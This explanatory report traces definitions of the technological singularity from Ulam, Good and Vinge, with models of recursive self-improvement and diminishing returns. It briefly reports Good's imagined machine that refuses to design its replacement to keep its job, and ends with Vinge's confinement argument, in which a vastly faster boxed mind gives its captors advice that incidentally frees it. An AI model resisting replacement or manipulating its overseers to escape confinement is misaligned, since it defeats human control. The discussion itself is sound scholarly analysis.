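# Definitions of the technological singularity: Good, Vinge and the strong-AI account

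## What is a singularity, and how did the word come to be applied to technology?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point, or short period, in history at which technological change transforms human life so deeply that earlier ways of understanding it no longer apply. Most writers expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, but they agree on little else. Some mean a runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines. Others mean the date past which nobody can foresee the future, the day the first machine matches a human mind, or a stretch of years in which technology changes extremely fast. A person could consistently expect one of these and reject the others.

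The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it has older and more exact meanings. Some of the disagreement about the technological singularity arises from mixing the mathematical and physical meanings.

### The mathematical sense

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or loses the regular behaviour it has elsewhere. One example is the function 1/(1 − t), with t read as time. The function equals 1 at t = 0, 2 at t = 0.5, 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99 and 1,000 at t = 0.999. At t = 1 it has no value, because the formula requires dividing by zero. Just after t = 1 its values are negative, which would make no sense for a number of people or machines.

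Exponential growth never reaches a singularity. A quantity that doubles every year is about a thousand times larger after ten years and more than 10³⁰ times larger after a hundred, but it is always finite. Its percentage growth is the same every year. The rate of change of 1/(1 − t), however, is 1/(1 − t)², the square of the quantity itself, so its percentage growth rises in proportion to its size. Going from 1 to 2 takes half a unit of time, from 2 to 4 a quarter, and from 4 to 8 an eighth, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on add up to 1, infinitely many doublings fit into one unit of time, and the quantity grows without limit as t approaches 1. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. The phrase "exponential growth towards the singularity", common in popular writing, is therefore a mistake if one takes the mathematics literally.

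In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the previous two thousand years, as IBTimes UK recounts in *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026). Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. For some decades it predicted population better than many demographers' projections, but from about 1993 actual growth fell behind it. According to Time magazine's report on the paper, von Foerster did not really believe that the population would become infinite. Infinitely many people cannot exist, so something that the formula leaves out had to break the trend. A finite-time singularity in a fitted curve is best understood as the latest date at which the trend must break, and it gives no information about what will replace that trend.

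### The physical sense, and the event horizon

The best-known singularity in physics lies at the centre of a black hole, a region whose gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. Physicists have not agreed on a strict definition of a singularity, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). The most widely accepted criterion is that spacetime is singular if it contains a path that a particle could follow for only a finite time and that cannot be extended. The particle would, in the article's phrase, "run out of world". In a standard black hole, such paths end at the centre, and the curvature of spacetime, which we experience as gravity, grows without limit towards it.

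Physicists disagree about whether singularities exist in nature. Many take a singularity as a sign that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, has been applied to conditions it cannot describe. They note that Newton's formula also gives an infinite result for a particle with no size, and nobody concludes that real particles have infinite gravity. Other physicists accept singularities as a surprising but consistent feature of the world. On either view, the calculation cannot continue past the singularity.

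The event horizon is the boundary around the centre of a black hole from inside which no signal can escape. Unlike at the singularity, known physics does not break down there. For a black hole with the mass of the sun, the horizon would lie about three kilometres from the centre. Conditions at the horizon need not be extreme. A body of water at ordinary density, with the mass of a couple of hundred million suns, would already lie within its own horizon, though it would then collapse.

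The equations did once seem to fail at the horizon too, since the standard way of writing them produces an infinity at that distance. But a better choice of coordinates, published in 1958, removes it, as the open textbook site LibreTexts explains. The infinity belonged to the labelling, much as lines of longitude run together at the North Pole without anything being wrong with the ground there. A traveller who fell through the horizon might therefore notice nothing special. (She might also be dead already, because gravity pulls harder on the nearer end of a body than on the farther end, and around some black holes the difference is lethal well before the horizon.)

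A distant observer sees the same fall differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if the traveller flashes a light at every tick of her watch, the flashes reach the observer at longer and longer intervals, and the observer never sees the one she sends as she crosses the boundary. The traveller cannot locate the boundary, even in principle, by any combination of measurements made on the spot, because its position depends on the whole future of the black hole, including matter that has yet to fall in.

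Writers on technology have often confused the centre of a black hole with its horizon. Brand (1999), in *The Singularity*, described both correctly and quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that at the singularity "our ability to predict the future would break down", but a few paragraphs later he placed the unknowable future "beyond the imagined event horizon". The confusion is understandable, because the horizon is a better image than the centre for a future that nobody can see into. For the same reason, this report calls the definition of the technological singularity by unpredictability the event-horizon account.

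People who reach the technological singularity should expect a violent break if it resembles the centre of a black hole, but they may pass it without noticing if it resembles the horizon. In that case, only people looking on from before the event face a barrier. On a strict reading of the physics, a traveller cannot detect crossing the horizon, so someone who announces that humanity has already crossed it is reporting something they could not have observed.

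### Ulam's recollection of von Neumann

The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe the course of technology is in a memorial to John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who founded game theory and helped to lay the foundations of electronic computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, his friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes it was making in how people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

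Ulam's sentence about the singularity is weak evidence for von Neumann's views. Ulam describes what "one conversation" between them was about, and either man could have chosen the word. He didn't put the sentence in quotation marks, although he did quote the one just before it as von Neumann's own words, expressing a fear that civilisation might come to care less for abstract science.

Later writers have been less careful. Smith points out in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes* that Forbes printed a version as a 1958 statement by von Neumann, who was already dead by then. Singularity Weblog's *John von Neumann and the Original Vision of the Technological Singularity* credits von Neumann as the first person to speak of a looming "event horizon" in human history, an expression that Ulam did not use.

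The "essential singularity" in Ulam's sentence is a technical term in mathematics. The function 1/(1 − t) has a simpler kind of singularity at t = 1. Multiplying the function by (1 − t) removes it, so a mathematician knows exactly how the function grows as t approaches 1. An essential singularity can't be removed this way. The standard example is e raised to the power 1/t, near t = 0. Its values grow towards infinity as t approaches zero from above, but shrink towards zero as t approaches from below. If t can be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely many times, however close to t = 0 one looks. If Ulam meant the term in this sense, his image was of behaviour that settles into no pattern, and had little to do with a quantity growing to infinity.

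He may have meant only "fundamental", but the memorial offers some support for the technical reading. On the next page, Ulam described how von Neumann drew on his enormous knowledge of history to forecast events, and called this "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation means extending a function from a region where it is known into one where it is not, and a singularity is a point where the extension can fail. The two remarks fit together well, since the singularity in history would be a point where extrapolating from the past might fail. But Ulam did not connect them himself, so this remains a conjecture.

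Ulam's sentence does not mention intelligent machines, although the same memorial covers von Neumann's work on computers, his unfinished theory of automata and his interest in the nervous system. Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer and mathematician who did more than anyone to spread the term, quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He added that von Neumann appeared to be thinking of "normal progress" and not of the creation of superhuman intellect.

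Von Neumann's published remarks also support this reading. In a 1955 passage, included in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, he wrote of a "maturing crisis of technology", which he saw as a conflict between new technology and existing geographical and political units. He worried that the technology had outgrown the countries that possessed it.

The word became linked to machine minds later. In January 1983 Vinge wrote in the magazine Omni that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity", which he compared to the centre of a black hole. The *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the passage. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a list of his writings, Vinge calls this column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Before it became famous, the word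 therefore had at least two uses, first for technological change in general and then for the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

### What a definition can fix on

In this report, strong AI means AI that matches humans across the whole range of intellectual tasks, which many people now call artificial general intelligence (AGI). The philosopher John Searle used the term differently, for a thesis about whether a programmed computer has a mind. Superintelligence means any mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It need not be a machine. Vinge thought that people might reach it through intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence through interfaces, networks or biology instead of building a separate AI.

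Recursive self-improvement is a process in which each gain in a system's ability helps produce the next. Engineers already do a weak version of this when they use computers to design faster computers. In the strong version, the machine does the designing. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Writers call it "hard" if it takes days to months and "soft" if it takes years to decades.

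Definitions of the singularity differ in the feature they focus on. A definition may focus on a trigger, the emergence of a certain kind of mind, or on a mechanism, usually recursive self-improvement. It may focus on the pace of change, or on a consequence, usually that people can no longer predict what will happen.

The main accounts choose as follows:

- The account that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 of an "intelligence explosion", fixes on the mechanism: machines design better machines, which design better ones again.
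- The event-horizon account, which readers usually attach to Vinge, fixes on the consequence.
- The strong-AI account fixes on the trigger, and dates the singularity to the moment at which strong AI first exists.
- The accelerating-change account, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, fixes on the pace.

Individual texts usually combine several of these features. Vinge's 1993 essay contains all four within its first page or so: minds greater than human, their creation of still greater ones, much faster progress, and a point at which "our old models must be discarded". Readers have understandably taken different definitions from it. The entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction covers both a radical transformation of society by technology and, more specifically, the point at which AGI outpaces human intelligence. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry starts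 with the mathematical sense, a graph that veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. It then describes technology accelerating into unpredictable regions, which combines the pace of change with its consequences.

The four features often occur together because they can be links in one causal chain. Somebody builds a sufficiently able machine, the machine takes over the design of its successors, progress speeds up, and onlookers can no longer predict what comes next. If every link held, and each followed quickly on the last, the choice of definition would hardly matter, because the four dates for the singularity would fall within a few months or years of each other. But each link is an empirical claim, and any of them could fail. A machine might equal a human engineer in every respect, and the next improvement might still be as hard for it to make as it is for human engineers.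 The singularity would then have happened on the strong-AI account but not on Good's.

Ulam's sentence fits only part of this scheme. It includes a pace, the accelerating progress of technology, and a consequence, the end of human affairs as people know them. That consequence is broader than the one in the event-horizon account, since a way of life can end in a way that everyone foresaw. The sentence includes no trigger or mechanism, so citing von Neumann does not support the claim that the singularity must begin with a thinking machine.

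## What did Good mean by an intelligence explosion?

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is mostly about how a brain, or an artificial neural network, might store memories and meanings. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, gave the intelligence explosion a few paragraphs near the start and two sentences in the conclusions. The argument itself takes three sentences, which Vinge and many later writers have quoted. Its steps are these:

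1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

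### What the steps assume

The definition in step 1 requires far more than strong AI, since a machine that only equalled the best human at everything would not meet it. Good treated the gap between the two as a question of cost. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because the usual method of making human brains was easier. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He gave no argument for the factor of two. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed that a machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times as much as one with the potential of a small lizard, and that a small percentage more would then buy a baby Newton. These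 guesses link strong AI to ultraintelligence, which is where the explosion argument begins.

Good does not spell out why a machine that can outdesign people should also be able to improve on itself, but there is a natural argument for it. Suppose that human engineers, working at their best, build machine A. A is a better designer than they are, so it can design something better than their best work, which is A itself. Its successor B is a better designer again, and can improve on itself by the same reasoning. This works only if something better than A is possible, and if a "better" machine is better at designing machines in particular, since a successor that improved only at chess would end the chain.

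Good also considered a machine that refuses to design its replacement because it doesn't want to lose its job, an idea he took from a science-fiction story. He wrote that such a machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. His intelligence explosion therefore includes both a series of successor machines and a single machine that keeps improving itself.

The proviso about docility applies only to step 5, so the explosion in step 4 goes ahead whether or not anyone can control the machine. Later writers often miss this point. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, quoted the passage in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) but ended the last sentence just before the proviso. Good was both hopeful and worried. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He then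 cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and valued the machine at a million times that, "although the sign is uncertain". In a lecture printed by IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he had already written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem.

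Good did not use the word "singularity" in the passages of the 1965 paper that describe the explosion, or in the texts of 1959 and 1962. Nor did he argue that the future after the explosion is unknowable, though he came close in passing. In the conclusions of the 1965 paper he predicted that the explosion would transform society in an "unimaginable way", and in the introduction he asked who he was to guess what design principles the later machines would devise. His argument does not depend on these remarks, and he made many predictions about the future himself. He expected the machines to cause social problems and perhaps solve them, and people to fear, respect and possibly love the machines. In the 1962 essay he foresaw overpopulation once the machines had eliminated disease, and unemployment once they had designed efficient robots.

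That essay also comes closest to defining the explosion, in a note that gives the meaning of "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". This definition only compares growth with the past, so an explosion does not require infinite growth, or even growth that speeds up for ever.

### The step that Good did not prove

Step 4 of the 1965 argument does not follow from step 3, although Gizmodo has called the argument "a simple and elegant proof". Suppose a line of machines has ability, on some scale, of 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none ever reaches 2. An explosion also requires each improvement to add enough ability to keep later gains from shrinking in this way.

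Philosophers have since separated the two claims. Thorstad (2024) describes a hypothesis that starts with artificial agents gaining the ability to improve their own intelligence and adds that their intelligence will grow at a rapidly accelerating rate. David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which is that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

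In 1962 Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. He also wondered whether a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a business can when it grows too large. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. But earlier in the same essay he had written that an explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow, and he repeated the word in the three sentences of 1965 without mentioning a ceiling.

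A simple model shows how much the missing premise matters. Suppose each improvement to a machine leads, on average, to k further improvements of the same size. If k is 0.9, the first gain of 1 leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, then 0.729, and the total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10. If k is 1.1, the total grows without limit.

| Rounds completed | Total gain, k = 0.9 | Total gain, k = 1 | Total gain, k = 1.1 |
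|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 | 5 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 10 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 20 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 50 | 1,164 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 100 | 137,796 |

These processes are easy to confuse after five rounds if the measurements are rough. By the hundredth round, one has practically stopped and another is more than 20,000 times as large as it was at the fifth.

The quantity k comes from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Yudkowsky introduces the problem with the first man-made critical chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team achieved in Chicago on 2 December 1942. He adds that he is not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent. Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite had a k of 1.0006. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down after 28 minutes.

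The reaction was that slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Without them, the multiplication factor k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. It would have grown 1,200 times as fast with the same k, because each round would have taken much less time. An intelligence explosion likewise depends on both the return on each round of improvement and the length of a round.

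Yudkowsky describes three outcomes. If k is well below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which attempts at self-improvement soon stop producing gains. If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually raises the growth rate of the world economy. He attributes this view, without confirmation, to the economist Robin Hanson, who has predicted that the economy's doubling time could fall to between a month and a year. Yudkowsky reserves the word "explosion" for a k far above 1 with short rounds of self-improvement. Good's definition of "explosive" is looser and might well cover science in Hanson's economy too. But Good's mechanism requires smarter machines to design smarter machines, whereas an economy can speed up simply because it has more workers of human ability.

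Fermi understood uranium well enough to calculate in advance, to within a layer of bricks, when his pile would become critical. Yudkowsky points out that nobody understands cognitive algorithms that well.

### Explosive growth and infinite growth

Many authors model the process with an equation instead of a chain. Let I be the intelligence of the best machine on some scale, with I = 1 at the start, and suppose that its rate of growth depends on its current level:

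dI/dt = Iᵖ

The exponent p measures the returns to intelligence. Doubling the machine's intelligence makes it improve about 1.4 times as fast if p is 0.5, twice as fast if p is 1, and four times as fast if p is 2. The corresponding solutions are (1 + t/2)², eᵗ and 1/(1 − t).

| Time t | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
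| 0.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | past the singularity |

All three curves rise without limit, even the one with p = 0.5. Of the three, only p = 2 gives a finite-time singularity, at t = 1, but any p above 1 would give one. Climbing a small step at level I takes a time equal to the size of the step divided by Iᵖ, and adding up these times from I = 1 to infinity gives a total of 1/(p − 1). The curve therefore becomes infinite at t = 10 when p = 1.1, and at t = 100 when p = 1.01.

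*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, shows that growth faster than exponential need not end in a singularity. Whether it does depends on the equation. If I grows at the rate I × log I, its percentage growth rises for ever, but I is finite at every date. Starting from about 2.7 at t = 0, it reaches 15 at t = 1, about 1,600 at t = 2 and over 500 million at t = 3. An observer who saw monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% could therefore conclude that growth was faster than exponential, but not that a singularity lay ahead.

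The paper's more important criticism is that a continuous equation assumes each gain starts to produce further gains at once. Real machines improve in steps, because a new model can't help design its successor until someone has trained it, and a new chip can't speed up research until a factory has made it. The paper calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time.

Suppose p is still 2, but each generation takes a full year and adds the square of the current level. Intelligence then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but it never reaches a singularity, because only finitely many steps fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. The continuous version of the same rule reaches a singularity after one year.

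A series of improvements can reach infinity by a definite date only if the steps get shorter. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described how this might happen. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals, a pattern known as Moore's law. If AI systems running on computers took over the research that produced these doublings, each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers and so halve the wait for the next one. If the first doubling took 2 years, the next would take 1, then half a year, then a quarter. Since 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

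If each generation took two years and doubled the machines' speed, growth would be exponential, reaching 4 times the starting speed after four years and 1,024 times after twenty. If the generations instead shortened as Solomonoff supposed, but never below three months, the machines would be 32 times as fast as at the start after four years, the point at which speed becomes infinite in his model. They would be 512 times as fast after five years and more than 500 million times as fast after ten. This version has no singularity, though most people would still call the result an explosion.

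*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* turns this into a theorem. When growth comes in steps, a singularity occurs if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. If the generations take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, their total length has no limit, so no growth in ability, however fast, produces a singularity. If each generation takes half as long as the one before, adding the same small amount of ability every time is enough. A falling doubling time is therefore weak evidence of an approaching singularity, since it may fall because the gains are getting bigger while the generations take as long as ever.

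How short the generations can become depends on what the machines are improving. An earlier Forethought paper by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, on three types of intelligence explosion, separates three feedback loops: software, in which AI improves the programs and training methods behind AI; chip technology, in which it designs better chips; and chip production, in which it helps to make more of them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives times for such loops that range from seconds to decades. Rewriting the scaffold, the ordinary code through which a model uses tools and checks its work, can take seconds. Improving the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so the paper predicts that they will run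 out of improvements early unless the slower ones keep progressing.

The paper considers a minimum generation time very likely, and describes what would follow if each generation improved ability by a constant proportion. Progress would start at the exponential rate that human researchers sustain, accelerate as automation shortened the generations, settle into a much steeper exponential at machine speed, and finally level off. Only the acceleration would be faster than exponential, and progress would never become infinite. Even a uniform tenfold speed-up, which would not change the shape of the curve, would produce a decade's worth of progress each year. Predicting a finite-time singularity is therefore a much stronger claim than predicting an intelligence explosion, and evidence against such a singularity does not refute Good's prediction.

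### Diminishing returns

Critics of Good's argument can accept this mathematics and answer that k is below 1. The number of possible solutions to most interesting problems grows exponentially with the problem's size, and researchers find the easy improvements first. Ten times the effort may therefore add only a fixed gain. Yudkowsky states the objection in a severe form, in which an amount of work w improves a machine by log w. Under that assumption, millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy would. If w is a million, the first gain is about 13.8 (using natural logarithms). Reinvesting this gain raises the total by only about 0.00001, so improvement practically stops.

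Yudkowsky replies with several kinds of evidence of varying strength, including some from chess. Giving a fixed chess program exponentially more computing power raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, only linearly, as the objection predicts. But algorithms can also improve. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations per second, and with better algorithms the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion, about a fifth as many. The comparison shows that extra hardware isn't the only way to improve, but human programmers found those algorithms, and it doesn't show how many more remain to be found.

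Another difficulty is that the chess record cannot settle whether returns to computing power diminish, because the answer depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that Elo ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength, based on the odds of winning, so the same progress in chess is linear in Elo points and exponential in odds. Whether growth becomes infinite by a certain date is less sensitive to the scale, because if a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm.

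Yudkowsky bases another reply on human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he argues that improvements in brains did not become exponentially harder to find. He calls this argument incredibly oversimplified. It also relies on evidence about natural selection, and different improvements may be easy or hard for engineers.

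His best argument is that people could reinvest the gains from agriculture, science and computers in further discoveries, but could not use them to enlarge human brains or speed up human neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent by buying more hardware or rewriting its own code. Past growth happened without this kind of reinvestment, so its slow pace does not show that growth would also be slow with it.

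Yudkowsky gives a version of Solomonoff's calculation in which the doubling time starts at 18 months and halves after each doubling. The intervals of 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on add up to 36 months. He doesn't believe the figure, but he thinks the calculation rightly hints that faster researchers would make faster progress. It assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but Moore's law has needed more and more labour and money to keep going.

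Suppose instead that each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before, while the researchers become twice as fast. Each interval is then three-quarters as long as the previous one, and the intervals total 72 months instead of 36. If the research requirement doubles each time, the two effects cancel, every interval lasts 18 months, and growth is exponential. If the requirement more than doubles, progress slows down. In this model, the disagreement about diminishing returns is about whether the research needed for each doubling grows by a factor of more or less than 2.

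Yudkowsky argues that it would take a miraculous coincidence for chips to become much harder to improve exactly when AI systems started doing the research. The objection doesn't require this coincidence, because the difficulty may have been rising all along, hidden by the growing number of engineers. He makes a more useful point when he observes that computing power doubled faster than Intel's investment in developing and building its chips, which puts the number below 2 for the period he had in mind. But part of that investment went into factories, and researchers who think faster do not necessarily make a factory cheaper or quicker to build.

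Economists express the same opposing effects in a formula. In the model that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adapts from the economist Charles Jones, the exponent p equals 1 + λ − β when the supply of computers stays fixed. λ measures how much extra research comes from adding researchers, who partly duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth is faster than exponential only if λ is greater than β. In this version of the model, intelligence means computational efficiency, so the model describes a rapidly growing supply of AI labour of a given quality. It doesn't cover machines that also get cleverer, as Good's do.

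### Physical limits

Some critics argue that an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle, for instance because they think Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic rules out artificial minds. Yudkowsky refers readers to Chalmers and to *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), a survey by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, for replies to these critics. He treats the open problem as quantitative, and he also answers the argument from physical limits quantitatively.

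Yudkowsky concludes from the brain's slowness and inefficiency that physics would allow thought at least a million times as fast as ours, without exotic hardware. Neurons fire between about 2 and 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation in the brain releases about a million times the theoretical minimum heat at room temperature. A mind a million times as fast as ours would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky limits the claim to thinking that does not have to wait for the outside world. Research usually has to wait for experiments to finish and for factories to deliver.

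Other limits may take effect much earlier. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists several, including the best that silicon chips or neural networks can do and gaps in the available training data. An explosion could also stall because of a weakness in the system that started it. The paper warns that the process might end well below the limits of intelligence itself, although discussions of the subject sometimes assume it would reach them.

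A limit of this kind rules out infinite growth, but it may be high enough to allow an explosion in Good's sense. A millionfold increase in speed takes about twenty doublings. If machines went through these in a few years and then stopped improving, science could still have advanced far faster than ever before.

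## What did Vinge mean by the singularity?

Vinge explained the singularity in essays, talks and interviews over about thirty years. He nearly always began with technology producing minds more intelligent than any human's. He also expected progress to be much faster after that, and he claimed that people living before it cannot know what will follow. It is hard to tell whether he meant these two claims as part of the definition or only as predictions, because his explanations varied.

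### The column of 1983

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. In a 2001 interview with the magazine Locus, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he recalled thinking that if people ever made an intelligence equal to a human's, things would very soon be different. The result would be "in some sense unknowable", because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans.

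Vinge's column in the January 1983 issue of Omni ran to about 900 words. In it, he wrote that humans would create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would pass beyond human understanding as a result. He compared this singularity to the centre of a black hole rather than its horizon.

Vinge, himself a science-fiction writer, wrote that the singularity already troubled a number of writers in the genre because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, an author needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

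When Blaschke interviewed him for the magazine Strange Horizons in 2003, Vinge described the workarounds in more detail. A writer can set civilisation back with a huge disaster or, as he did in the novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, invent regions of space where nature limits technology. He also mentioned that neither he nor his readers are post-human, a difficulty that has little to do with forecasting. A novelist needs characters whom readers can follow, so novelists might be unable to write about a future even if an economist could still predict a good deal about it.

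### The argument of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, set the idea out at length. He gave the "precise cause" of the coming change as the creation, by technology, of entities with greater than human intelligence, and he listed four ways in which it might happen:

- Computers "wake up" and are superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman entity.
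- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Only the first of these is AI in the usual sense. Vinge discussed networks and interfaces as forms of intelligence amplification, which he thought was probably much easier than building a mind from nothing, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. His proposed research projects included letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments and studying connections to the optic nerve, which might carry about a million bits a second. He thought the internet was advancing fastest and might bring on the singularity first.

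Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence that one of them would succeed. But the routes are not independent. He noted that the first three rely largely on better computer hardware, so all three would be held up if hardware stopped improving. The list also shows that Vinge's singularity does not require one of Good's ultraintelligent machines. It would occur if biologists produced people of superhuman intelligence, even if no machine ever thought.

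Vinge explained the speed-up he expected by comparing ways of solving problems. Natural selection tests a solution by letting animals live or die with it. Humans can simulate the results of an action in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Superhuman minds would run these simulations much faster still. Vinge saw no reason why the resulting progress would not include the creation of even more intelligent entities, in even less time.

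Vinge wrote only after this that it was fair to call "this event" a singularity, and he described it as a point where "our models must be discarded". A few paragraphs earlier he had used "this event" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, and had asked what its consequences would be. The most natural reading is that the phrase still means the creation of such minds, and that having to discard our models is one of the consequences. But the sentence about models is worded like a definition, and someone who read it on its own would reasonably take it for one.

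Vinge reported that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place their unimaginable beings millions of years ahead, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to the time after humans. The wall is as close as he came to the image of a horizon, and the phrase "event horizon" does not occur in the paper.

### Two essences

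In his 1993 paper, Vinge described the essence of the singularity in two different ways. Commenting on von Neumann, he wrote that it was "superhumanity", without which people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. Some pages later, he wrote that it was the "intellectual runaway".

The second remark comes from a passage on how the singularity might fail to happen. Searle may have been right that running a program is not enough for having a mind, or single neurons may do far more computing than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of the early 1990s might have had as much as ten orders of magnitude less computing power than a brain. In either case, Vinge reasoned, engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing computers. Hardware improvements would level off, nothing would ever wake up, and the runaway would not begin.

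Superhuman intelligence could exist without a runaway. Suppose somebody builds a mind far better than any human's, but its attempts to improve on itself end in what Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. That world would have been through the singularity if superhuman intelligence is what defines it, but not if the runaway is.

The 1993 paper does not settle such a case. Vinge could leave it open because in both passages he was contrasting the singularity with the same alternative, a golden age predicted by the biologist Gunther Stent, in which progress ends. Stent's world has neither superhuman minds nor a runaway, so either feature is enough to distinguish the singularity from it.

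Vinge's later statements suggest that he meant the arrival of superhuman intelligence. In *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired*, Kelly (1995) asked him what a singularity would mean for a culture. Vinge called his vision "very narrow". He said that if people ever make machines as smart as humans, it is a small leap to imagine machines smarter than any human soon afterwards, "and that's it". On this account, strong AI is the last step before the singularity.

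For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson (1998) invited 34 people, including Good, to criticise the idea. Thirteen did so, but not Good, and Vinge replied to each of them. He reduced his position to two points: the creation of superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for some years, and its existence would bring forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He did not include the runaway in either point. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked about "verticality", a nearly vertical rise in the rate of technological progress, Vinge replied that it was just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence.

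In a message to the mailing list where the discussion continued, Vinge also left open how fast the transition would be. He divided the possible futures into a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff and no singularity, so a slow transition to superintelligence would still count as a singularity.

### What he took from Good and von Neumann

In 1993, Vinge quoted Good's three sentences on the intelligence explosion and wrote that Good had "captured the essence of the runaway". But he objected to the last sentence, with its proviso that the machine be docile. He argued that the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees.

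Vinge gave two arguments against the engineer Eric Drexler's plan for using superhuman machines safely, which he described as Good's machine with a dose of caution. In the first, about confinement, you are shut in a house and can talk to your captors only through a narrow channel. They think a million times more slowly than you do, so five years of planning for you would be less than three minutes for them. Vinge had little doubt that you could eventually offer them helpful advice that would incidentally set you free.

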